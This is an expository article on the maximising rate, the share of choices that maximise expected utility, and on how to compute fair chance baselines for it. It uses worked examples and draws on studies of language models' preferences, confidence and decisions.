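# Measuring how often choices maximise expected utility, and the chance baselines for judging the rate

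## Expected utility, menus and the maximising rate

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It recommends taking the option whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by their probability. Economists, psychologists and, more recently, researchers who study language models have wanted to know how closely real choosers follow that advice. The simplest way to find out is to give a person or an AI system a series of decision problems and work out which option is best in each. The maximising rate is the fraction of problems in which the chooser takes the best option. It is easy to compute but harder to interpret, partly because someone who picks blindly will also choose the best option some of the time.

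### Expected utility

The menu in a decision problem is the set of options open to the chooser, and menu size is the number of options. Each option can lead to one or more outcomes. Each outcome has a probability, which depends on the option, and a utility, which is a number for how much the chooser wants that outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The menu has two options, taking the umbrella or leaving it at home, and the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, and getting wet has a utility of 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking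 the umbrella maximises expected utility.

In general, the expected utility of an option $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes $o$, $P_a(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the chooser picks $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. When the outcomes are sums of money and utility is simply the amount, expected utility goes by the older name of expected value.

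The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding 100 to each never changes which option has the highest expected utility. Changing the relative spacing of the utilities can. Suppose the three outcomes of the walk keep the same order as before but have utilities of 4 (dry, with umbrella), 2 (wet) and 8 (dry, hands free). Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. An analyst who knows only how a chooser ranks the outcomes often can't tell which gamble is best for that chooser.

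### Where the standard comes from

Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that utility is not proportional to money, because each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they already are. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, is a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, although its expected value is the same for both.

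This leaves the question of where the utility numbers come from. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* showed how to derive them from a person's choices between gambles, and most later work builds on this method. In one of their examples, a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To learn whether coffee is closer to tea or to milk in his preferences, one can offer him either a cup of coffee or a glass with a 50–50 chance of containing tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, it is closer to tea. Varying the odds gives a more precise measurement. If he is indifferent when the glass has a 70 per cent chance of containing tea, then coffee has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1.

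The method works only if the person's preferences are consistent in the ways that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out as axioms. The person must be able to compare any two prospects. Someone who prefers *u* to *v* and *v* to *w* must also prefer *u* to *w*. A sufficiently small chance of something much better or much worse must not overturn a preference. A gamble that resolves in two stages must count the same as a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. Anyone who satisfies these axioms has a set of utilities, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the value of every gamble equals its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that this is close to a definition, writing that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the quantity for which taking averages in this way is legitimate.

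Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, and the gambles in their argument have stated odds. Many decisions come with no stated odds. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, extended the theory to these decisions by letting probability stand for a person's own degree of belief. The result is subjective expected utility (SEU). Joyce (2009), in *Savage's Theory*, summarises the central theorem as saying that any decision maker whose preferences obey Savage's constraints ranks acts by their expected utility.

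Neither theorem requires the chooser to calculate expected utilities. A shopper who has never heard of probability can satisfy the axioms, and doing the calculations on paper doesn't guarantee that someone's choices will satisfy them. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, applies the theory to language models in the same way, assessing their observed choices without attributing any particular internal computation to the models.

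Not everyone accepts expected utility as the standard, either. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on the theory's rivals, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends, but discusses four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded values, goods that can't readily be compared, probabilities that nobody can state precisely, and aversion to risk. Helzner claims only that if expected utility is the standard, a careful measure of conformity to it is useful. A maximising rate needs the same condition, because a low rate may come from a chooser who makes mistakes or from one who has reasons to follow a different theory.

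### The maximising rate

Take $n$ decision problems. In problem $i$ the menu is $M_i$ and the chooser picks $c_i$. The maximising rate is the share of problems in which the chosen option has the highest expected utility on its menu:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,EU(c_i) = \max_{a \in M_i} EU(a)\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the equality holds (a hit) and 0 otherwise (a miss). The expected utilities come from the reference utility, meaning the utility function and probabilities the analyst uses to decide which option is best.

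The treatment of ties and unusable answers should be fixed before counting. If several options tie for the highest expected utility, picking any of them is a hit, since the theory permits them all. $n$ should include only the problems with a usable answer. In his experiments with language models, Helzner recorded unparseable replies as missing. Substituting a default option would have added hits or misses that the model never produced.

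The statistic has no settled name. Helzner calls it the "SEU-maximizer rate" and computes it on simulated choices, where he knows the right utilities because the simulation supplies them. Psychologists, whose subjects mostly choose among money gambles, tend to speak of the share of choices that maximise expected value. This share is the maximising rate with utility set equal to money.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, reports a "utility maximization score" that is closely related to the maximising rate. The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to its choices. They then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The score is the fraction of questions in which the model names the outcome with the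 highest fitted utility. The painting question involves no gamble, since the model saves whichever painting it names. The score therefore measures how often a model's free answers agree with its own pairwise preferences, not how well it weighs risks, which the study tests separately with lotteries.

Some researchers prefer a yes-or-no classification to a rate. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made 75 decisions about lotteries, drawn from 15 distinct menus, and it classes each person as an expected-utility maximiser or not. An advantage of this approach is that it can accept both cautious and adventurous people, as long as each is consistent. Helzner argues for a graded measure because real choosers satisfy axioms like those of expected utility only approximately. A strict yes-or-no test fails both someone who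 strays once in 75 decisions and someone who strays thirty times, whereas a rate distinguishes between them.

### A small data set

The calculations in later sections use the following invented data set. An agent faces 12 decision problems. Problems 1 to 4 have two options each, problems 5 to 8 have three, and problems 9 to 12 have four. This mix is similar to the one in Helzner's experiments, where each problem had two, three or four options at random. All outcomes are sums of money with stated probabilities, and for now utility equals the number of dollars.

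Problem 1 has a menu of two:

| Option | What it pays | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 40 dollars for certain | 40 |
| B (best) | 100 dollars with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

The agent takes the certain 40 dollars. Option B has the higher expected utility, so this choice is a miss, with a utility gap of 10.

Problem 9 has a menu of four:

| Option | What it pays | Expected utility |
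|---|---|---|
| A | 25 dollars for certain | 25 |
| B | 35 dollars with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing | 0.8 × 35 = 28 |
| C (chosen, best) | 50 dollars with probability 0.5, 20 with probability 0.3, 10 with probability 0.2 | 25 + 6 + 2 = 33 |
| D | 200 dollars with probability 0.1, otherwise 5 | 20 + 4.5 = 24.5 |

Here the agent picks C, which is a hit. It picks the best option in 8 of the 12 problems, so its maximising rate is 8/12, or 0.67.

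### Scoring the choice or the result

By design, that calculation does not depend on what the agent actually won. This distinguishes the maximising rate from the more familiar method of judging decisions by their outcomes.

Suppose a second agent takes option B in problem 1 and wins nothing, while the first agent gets 40 dollars. The second agent still took the option with the higher expected utility. Over a thousand such problems, it would collect about 50,000 dollars and the first agent would collect 40,000. Scoring by results would mark the second agent's choice wrong about half the time, depending only on chance, even though the choice is the same every time. It could also mark a poor choice right. Option D in problem 9 has the lowest expected utility of the four, but one time in ten it pays 200 dollars, more than any other option on the menu.

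Helzner points out that a decision's result depends on how the uncertainty resolves, which the decision maker can't control. He accepts that results can indicate the quality of decisions under strong assumptions, for instance when the chooser has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A long series of bets with known odds comes close to meeting those assumptions, but a few dozen one-off decisions don't, so a score based on winnings from them will reflect a good deal of luck.

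Winnings can be observed directly, but to score choices the analyst has to calculate the best option on each menu, using utilities and probabilities that may be wrong for the chooser. With printed odds and cash prizes, at least the probabilities are reliable. When Helzner had language models choose which insurance claims to send for investigation, he had neither stated odds nor an answer key. Making a key would have meant asking experts, who differ in what they would choose.

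### What 0.67 leaves open

The agent's rate is calculated correctly, but it is hard to interpret without specifying whose utilities define "best". The choice in problem 1 is a miss if the agent values every dollar equally, but an agent that cares more about the first 40 dollars than about the next 60 could be maximising its expected utility by taking the guaranteed amount. Such risk-averse choosers are common. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* classes 53 people as expected-utility maximisers, of whom 52 were risk-averse and only one was risk-neutral, as scoring by expected value assumes.

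The maximising rate also has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If exactly one option is best, choosing at random maximises expected utility half the time on a menu of two and a quarter of the time on a menu of four. A rate of 0.67 over twelve problems would therefore be modest if every menu had two options and strong if every menu had four. The data set mixes menu sizes, so its baseline has to reflect the mixture.

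Different kinds of agent could score 8 out of 12. One might usually see which option is best but make mistakes when two are close. Another might maximise most of the time but occasionally pick at random, however much is at stake. A third might always follow a fixed rule, such as "never take an option that might pay nothing, and among the rest take the one with the highest expected value". In problem 1 this rule excludes the gamble and leaves the 40 dollars. In problem 9 it excludes only option B, and the best remaining option is C. The agent that was tested made both of these choices, and an agent following the rule would make them every time.

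## Deciding which option counts as the best

Suppose a person can take 45 dollars for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars. If utility is the number of dollars, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and is the better option. If utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the certain 45 dollars has a utility of about 6.7 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the certain money is better. Whether taking the 45 dollars counts as a hit or a miss therefore depends on the reference utility.

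A much gentler curve than the square root is enough to reverse the answer. Let utility be $x^r$, where $r = 1$ means that every dollar counts equally and a smaller $r$ means more caution. The two options tie when

$$45^r = 0.5 \times 100^r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.45} \approx 0.87.$$

Anyone with an $r$ below 0.87 should take the 45 dollars. In problem 1 of the invented data set, where the certain amount is 40 dollars, the tie is at an $r$ of about 0.76. With square-root utility ($r = 0.5$), the agent's choice of the certain 40 dollars therefore becomes a hit. Its choice in problem 9 stays a hit, because option C has an expected utility of 5.5 and the next best option, the certain 25 dollars, has 5.0. If the best options in the other ten problems stayed the same, the agent's hit rate would rise from 8/12 to 9/12 without any change in its behaviour.

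### Money at face value

The simplest reference utility is the amount of money. Anyone can check the scoring from the printed odds and prizes, and the standard is the same for every chooser. Money is also the right standard for some jobs. For example, a program that places thousands of small bets for a large firm should aim for the highest average return.

When people are spending their own money, scoring by expected value counts ordinary caution as a mistake, and the size of the resulting error depends on which problems the experimenter chose. In the earlier choice between a certain amount and a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, this scoring makes the gamble best whenever the certain amount is below 50 dollars. But a person with square-root utility should take the certain amount whenever it is above 25 dollars. Someone who maximises square-root utility without error would therefore get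 a maximising rate of zero if all the certain amounts lay between 25 and 50 dollars, and 100 per cent if they all lay outside that range. Risk aversion is also common enough for this to matter, since nearly all the maximisers in the lottery experiment described earlier were risk-averse.

### Utilities written into the instructions

An experimenter can instead tell the chooser what to value. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine language models. In one of their tasks, a model read a patient's details and decided whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In some prompts, they told the model how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to test a healthy one.

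If missing a sick patient costs $r$ times as much as an unnecessary test, and the patient is sick with probability $p$, then not testing has an expected cost of $pr$ and testing has an expected cost of $1-p$. Testing is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for $r$, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. They also put the same decisions to the models in two other ways, one stating the threshold outright and the other describing a bet that gains $r$ points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. A chooser who maximises expected points would take the same action in all three versions.

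Smolin and Wilder used each model's answers to estimate the probability at which it switched from one action to the other. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to the instructed values than the two weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B. Weaker models' thresholds also changed with the prompt's wording. Models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet.

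Smolin and Wilder note in a footnote that risk aversion could explain the difference in the bets. Payoffs stated in points generally have this weakness, because the experimenter intends the points as utilities but a chooser may treat them like money and be cautious about them. One remedy is to reward choosers with lottery tickets for a single prize. Someone who maximises expected utility then wants as many tickets as possible on average, whatever their attitude to money, because each ticket adds the same amount to the probability of winning.

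Stipulated utilities are suitable for testing whether a system can carry out a policy set by someone else, but they reveal little about what it would pursue if left alone. A low rate could mean that the model ignored the instruction, or that it tried to follow it and got the arithmetic wrong.

### Utilities fitted to the choices being scored

To score an agent by its own values, an analyst can infer the utilities that best explain its choices. Using those utilities to score the same choices tends to overstate how often the agent maximises expected utility, because the utilities were chosen to fit those choices.

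Choosing $r$ after seeing the choices can raise the score even of an agent that decides by flipping a coin. Suppose the agent chooses between a certain 40 dollars and a 50 per cent chance of 100, then between a certain 45 dollars and the same gamble. With any reference utility fixed in advance, it will score 50 per cent on average. If the analyst chooses $r$ afterwards, an $r$ of 0.5 makes both choices hits when the agent took the certain money both times, an $r$ of 1 does when it gambled both times, and an $r$ of 0.8 does when it turned down the 40 but accepted the 45. No value of $r$ fits taking the 40 and turning down the 45, but one of those two choices still counts as a hit. The four patterns are equally likely, so the average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 87.5 per cent.

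The inflation can be worse when each outcome has its own utility. Suppose the coin flipper compares three outcomes, X, Y and Z, in all three possible pairs. There are eight patterns of choice. Six are consistent with a ranking, so the analyst can find utilities that match all three choices. The other two are cycles, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and the best ranking still matches two of the three choices. The average score is 11/12, or 92 per cent. With four outcomes and six pairs, it is still 90 per cent. If no outcome appears in more than one pair, it is 100 per cent. The average falls towards 50 per cent only as the number of comparisons per outcome grows.

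A rate calculated this way is still useful as an upper limit. If 30 per cent of choices are misses even with the best-fitting $r$, no other $r$ can do better, so the agent does not maximise any utility function of that shape. Some tests extend this reasoning to every possible utility function. An analyst can also run the fitting procedure on simulated coin flips and compare the resulting rate with the agent's.

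### Utilities fitted on some choices and tested on others

Leaving some choices out of the fit removes the circularity. If the analyst fits utilities to the coin flipper's choices on two of the three pairs and uses them to predict the third, the prediction will be right half the time, as it should be for random choices.

*Utility Engineering* did this on a large scale. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. Each model saw each pair ten times in each order and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers treated the share of answers for an outcome as the probability that the model preferred it.

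They then fitted what is known as a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. To find how often a model will choose $x$ over $y$, take the gap between the two means and divide it by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then $\Phi(d)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If $x$ has a mean of 1.0, the other outcome has a mean of 0.5, and both variances are 0.5, this probability is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69 per cent. The researchers estimated a mean and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in total, from 8,965 pairs.

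The test used other pairs, drawn at random. In the conference version of *Utility Engineering*, utilities fitted to a coin flipper's choices predicted 50.3 per cent of its held-out preferences. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the figure was 92.0 per cent. Some random pairs are easy to predict, since the list of outcomes includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The fitting procedure instead favoured pairs with similar utilities, which would be harder to predict. So the 92 per cent is good evidence of a stable ranking, but it may overstate how well the utilities predict choices between similarly valued outcomes.

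*Utility Engineering* also reports that, in the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes contained a preference cycle. The comparison with the coin flipper gives a log probability of a cycle of −0.484 for the coin and −1.61 for GPT-4o. Even in base 10, −1.61 means more than 2 per cent, so the figure of under 1 per cent can't be GPT-4o's on that measure. Whichever base was used, GPT-4o had far fewer cycles than the coin. A low cycle rate shows that there is a ranking to fit, which any reference utility of this type needs, but not that the model acts on the ranking.

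When GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It showed a definite preference when the researchers changed the sum to 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. They interpreted the constant "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50–50 preference. Averaging also improved the fit across many models. An analyst who used only one order would have recorded a strong preference and scored later choices against it.

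Such utilities may also be a poor guide to how a model ranks gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the spacing between utilities by offering gambles, whereas the Thurstonian model infers it from how consistently a language model picks one outcome over another, so the two methods may disagree. The researchers checked by fitting a utility to each lottery directly and comparing it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap between the two was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.87). For weaker models, the lottery with the highest weighted average may therefore not be the one the model itself ranks highest.

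### Utilities elicited in a separate task

Held-out pairs have the same form as the pairs used to fit the utilities, so a stricter test takes the utilities from one task and scores behaviour in another. *Utility Engineering* does this with open-ended questions, such as one about a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility over 60 per cent of the time.

It is hard to know how impressive that is, because the study doesn't state how many questions it used, how many options each had, or what score a model would get by chance. The same omissions make another of its results hard to judge. The researchers retrained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, so that its pairwise choices would match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its score on the open-ended questions fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent, which they describe as mostly preserved. The table shows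 how many percentage points each score is from chance for several possible numbers of options per question.

| Options per question | Chance | Largest models (60%) | Llama before (36.6%) | Llama after (30.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | +10.0 | −13.4 | −20.0 |
| 3 | 33.3% | +26.7 | +3.3 | −3.3 |
| 4 | 25.0% | +35.0 | +11.6 | +5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0% | +50.0 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

Llama kept three quarters of its lead over chance with ten options, but lost more than half of it with four. With three, it fell from slightly above chance to slightly below. The menus may well have been long, since a museum has more than four paintings, but readers need to know the actual number of options. Uniform chance also may not be the right comparison. A model could name the most famous painting in a free answer and favour it in pairwise choices because its name appears so often in the training text, so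 the two answers would agree even if the model hadn't weighed anything.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for a link between fitted utilities and effort. They fitted utilities for seven language models in four domains: saving lives in different religious groups, saving lives in different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. Each of the 28 sets of utilities predicted the model's held-out pairwise choices well, with accuracies from 0.889 to 1.000 and a mean of 0.944.

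The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman paired an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking with one from the bottom third and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Without seeing the promises, a panel of three language models judged which of the two entries was better.

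If a model tried harder for outcomes it ranked highly, the entries written for top-third outcomes should have won more often. Excluding ties, they won 51.2 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The tasks did leave room for improvement that the judges could detect. When the researchers simply urged the models to do their best, their entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary ones.

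Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice task are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. Their experiment supports this, although an expected-utility maximiser could also have produced the null result. A maximiser would make an extra effort only if it expected this to raise its chance of winning and expected the sponsor to pay, so a model that treated the competition as fictional would have no reason to write better for one cause than for another. Models did respond to some promises, however. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries from a prompt that had no sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman picked those causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the drop could be a learned reaction to the wording. An accuracy of 0.944 on held-out pairs therefore justifies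 using the utilities to compute a maximising rate on more such pairs, but using them to score a different kind of behaviour requires separate evidence.

### Whose probabilities

Expected utility also depends on probabilities, so the analyst must again choose between an outside standard and the agent's own probabilities. With dice, urns of known composition or printed odds, the experimenter's probabilities are the obvious standard, provided the agent believes them, but most decisions outside the laboratory come without stated odds.

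In the kidney test with $r = 4$, testing is the right choice when the probability is above 20 per cent. A statistical model estimates a patient's risk at 30 per cent, but a language model estimates it at 15 per cent and decides against the test. That decision is a miss by the statistical estimate and a hit by the language model's own. Scoring against the outside probability tests knowledge and choice together, which is what a hospital would care about. Scoring against the agent's belief tests only whether the choice follows from the belief, so an agent with absurd beliefs can get a perfect score.

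*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the second approach. It compares what models earned under stated penalties for wrong answers with what they would have earned by acting optimally on their own confidence. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and declining to answer earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only with a confidence above 80 per cent. The models consistently earned less than the optimal policy would have, often much less, and the shortfall grew as the penalties rose. In several cases the model lost heavily where the policy would have scored near or above zero. Ignorance of the subject can't explain the shortfall, because the policy uses the model's own confidence, so the models must have made poor use of the information they had about their own reliability.

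A comparison like this assumes that the model's stated confidence fairly measures what it believes. Smolin and Wilder tested that assumption on the kidney patients, transcripts of Werewolf (a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and descriptions of social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each of 500 cases in each domain, they asked a model sixteen questions. Three asked in different forms how probable something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number, interpreted as the degree of belief, drives all sixteen answers.

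For the most capable models, the hidden number estimated from some of the answers put the others in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Asking once for a numerical probability captured over 90 per cent of this predictive power in the best models, but considerably less in weak ones. Stated probabilities are therefore a reasonable reference for a strong model. In a weak model, a mismatch between the stated probability and the decision may come from a poor report of the belief as much as from a poor decision.

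It also matters when the model is asked for its probability. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. If an analyst elicits the belief in one conversation and the decision in another, some decisions will look wrong even though they were right for the belief the model had reached at the time. Eliciting both in one conversation avoids this, but stating a probability first may change the decision.

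Beliefs and utilities are hard to separate when both are inferred from choices, without asking people for their beliefs. A person who takes 45 dollars over a chance of 100 may have square-root utility and believe the chance is 50 per cent, or value every dollar equally and believe the chance is 40 per cent. Varying the problems helps in principle, but in Helzner's simulations, choices without stated odds left beliefs and utilities only weakly determined at realistic sample sizes. Replacing some of these choices with gambles at known odds, while keeping the total number the same, narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1 per cent. With a few hundred choices or fewer, an analyst will usually do better to set the probabilities or the utilities independently of the choices.

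A model's beliefs can also affect its elicited utilities. *Utility Engineering* gives the example of a model that thinks cancer has already been cured. It may assign a low utility to news of a cure because, given its belief, the news changes nothing. An analyst might mistake the low utility for indifference to cancer.

### Whether expected utility is the right standard

Scoring choices by expected value treats caution as irrational, which is a common objection to maximising rates. The objection doesn't apply to expected utility theory, which allows any degree of caution as long as one utility function accounts for all of a person's choices. Replacing the linear reference utility with a curved one is enough to answer the objection.

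The harder cases are those where no utility function accounts for the choices. The best known is due to the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In its usual form, a person first chooses between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of five million in the second. With the utility of nothing set to zero, the first choice requires

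$$0.11\,U(1\text{ million}) > 0.10\,U(5\text{ million})$$

and the second requires the reverse. Whatever reference utility the analyst picks, at least one of the two choices can't be a hit unless the options tie, and then neither preference is strict.

The usual explanation is that such people violate the independence axiom, which requires that a component common to two options make no difference to the preference between them. Here the common component is an 89 per cent chance of a million, which is present in both options of the first problem and absent from the second. People disagree about whether the violation is a mistake. Someone may feel that giving up a guaranteed fortune is worse than slightly lowering an already small chance of one, and may still feel so after seeing the algebra. Helzner reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the same choices without any violation of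 independence. On Levi's analysis, the person need not have a definite preference between every pair of options.

Other theories recommend caution when the odds are unclear. Suppose the chance of winning the 100 dollars is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent, and nothing more is known. Maxmin expected utility ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the probabilities that the chooser takes seriously. Even if every dollar is valued equally, the gamble is then worth 30 dollars, less than the certain 45. An analyst who assumed a probability of 50 per cent would value the gamble at 50 dollars and count choosing the 45 as a failure to maximise expected utility.

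Helzner intends his own measure for those who adopt expected utility as their standard, and placing the same condition on the maximising rate answers such objections. A defender of maxmin can then accept that an agent took the option with the highest expected utility in 8 problems out of 12 and deny that the other four choices were errors. But under this condition the rate alone no longer supports calling anyone irrational, because that conclusion also needs an argument for expected utility as the standard.

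An analyst who prefers another theory to expected utility can sometimes use it to define the best option. Counting how often an agent picks the option with the highest maxmin value is straightforward. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, would also yield a number, but Helzner points out that this number would measure how accurately the theory describes the agent's choices rather than how well the agent conforms to a norm. Levi's theory does not fit this method because it allows two options to be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, so a menu may have no highest-ranked option to count.

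## Computing the chance baseline from the menus

Once the analyst has decided which option on each menu is best, working out how often a blind chooser would take it is mostly a matter of counting. Imagine an agent that numbers the options and rolls a fair die with that many faces. If a menu has $N$ options and only one is best, this uniform random chooser takes it with probability $1/N$. Adding these probabilities over all $n$ problems gives the expected number of hits, and dividing by $n$ gives the chance baseline:

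$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}$$

The invented data set has four menus of each size. A uniform random chooser would average 2 hits on the menus of two, 1.33 on the menus of three and 1 on the menus of four, for a total of 4.33 out of 12, compared with the agent's 8. The baseline is therefore 0.361, the same as (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3.

### Why the average menu size gives the wrong answer

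The chance baseline is the average of 1/n across the menus, where n is the number of options on a menu. Helzner gives this formula and notes that dividing 1 by the average menu size gives the same result only when all the menus are the same size. The menus in the data set have three options on average, so the second calculation gives 1/3, or 0.333. The error here is small, but it grows as the menu sizes spread out. If half the menus have two options and half have ten, the baseline is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.30, whereas the average size is six and 1/6 is 0.167. An agent with a maximising rate of 0.25 on those menus has done worse than chance, but would appear to have done well above chance if the average size were used.

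The shortcut never errs in the other direction. Call the average menu size $m$. For a menu of any size $N$,

$$\frac{1}{N} - \left(\frac{2}{m} - \frac{N}{m^2}\right) = \frac{(N-m)^2}{N m^2} \ge 0.$$

Averaged over all the menus, the expression in brackets is $2/m - 1/m = 1/m$. The average of $1/N$ is therefore at least $1/m$, with equality only if every menu has $m$ options. It is higher when menu sizes vary because removing options raises the chance of a lucky hit by more than adding the same number lowers it. Going from six options to two raises the chance from 0.167 to 0.5, while going from six to ten lowers it only to 0.1. Using the shortcut on menus of different sizes therefore understates the chance baseline and makes the agent look better than it is.

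### What the baseline does not depend on

A coin flip would pick the gamble in problem 1 half the time whether the gamble were worth 41, 50 or 50,000 dollars on average. The stakes and the utility gap may affect how often an agent that is trying to maximise chooses correctly, but they don't change the chance baseline.

The chance baseline also doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, which is easy to confuse with the number of options. In Helzner's insurance task, each claim had three possible consequences: neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that it deserved investigation. In the other task, the options were gambles on urns that paid 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars, so there were four possible consequences. Menu sizes in both tasks were drawn at random from two, three and four, so the expected baseline is 0.361 in each, not 1/3 in the first and 1/4 in the second. With about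 100 problems per task, random variation in menu size will typically move the actual baseline by about a percentage point, which is a reason to compute it from the menus the agent actually saw.

The two tasks did differ in their utility gaps. Under Helzner's starting assumptions, the best and worst options on a menu were typically 0.18 to 0.20 of the full utility scale apart for insurance claims, but only 0.10 to 0.12 apart for urns. An agent that tries to maximise but makes errors would therefore find the urns harder, although a uniform random chooser would score the same on both tasks.

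Changing the reference utility usually doesn't change the baseline either. Square-root utility raised the invented agent's score from 8 hits to 9, but each menu still had one best option, so the baseline stayed at 0.361. This holds only if the analyst fixes the utilities without looking at the choices. If the analyst fits them to the choices being scored, even random choices will score above $1/N$.

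The chance baseline depends on the number of different answers the agent could give. If it must choose one of four claims to investigate and also decide whether the case is urgent, there are eight possible answers, and chance is 1/8 if only one is best. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, treats questions with several parts in the same way, multiplying the guessing probabilities of the parts. It uses 1/2 for a yes-or-no part, $1/N$ for a part with a fixed list of $N$ answers, and 0 for free text or a number. The baseline is also close to 0 when someone can divide a sum of money in any proportion, since a random division will almost never be exactly the best one.

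People who guess may favour the first option or the safest one instead of picking every option with equal probability. If they do, the baseline has to reflect that habit.

### Ties, near-ties and duplicates

Since any of the tied options counts as a hit, the uniform random chooser scores one with probability $k/N$ when $k$ of the $N$ options tie for best, and the baseline becomes

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{k_i}{N_i}.$$

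Helzner notes that exact ties have probability zero when utilities vary continuously, but experimenters often use round amounts, which can produce ties. A sure 50 dollars and a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars tie if every dollar adds the same utility. They don't tie under square-root utility, so the analyst should recount the ties whenever the reference utility changes.

When every option ties, any choice is a hit, so the choice is no evidence of whether the agent maximises expected utility. Adding three such menus to the invented data set would raise the agent's rate from 8/12 (0.67) to 11/15 (0.73) and the baseline from 0.361 to 0.489, but the agent would still be 3.67 hits ahead of chance. These menus are better left out, along with any that offer only one option.

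Indifference can also look like error. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, ask whether people who see the same menus repeatedly learn to maximise or have preferences that allow indifference. Someone who takes one option today and another tomorrow may like both equally. If the reference utility values one option a cent more than the other, half of that person's choices will count as misses.

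A tolerance solves this problem, and a very small one is needed anyway because computers store most decimals inexactly. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program that tests for strict equality will miss a tie between a 10 per cent chance of 3 dollars and a certain 30 cents. A tolerance of a millionth of a dollar is enough to absorb such rounding errors.

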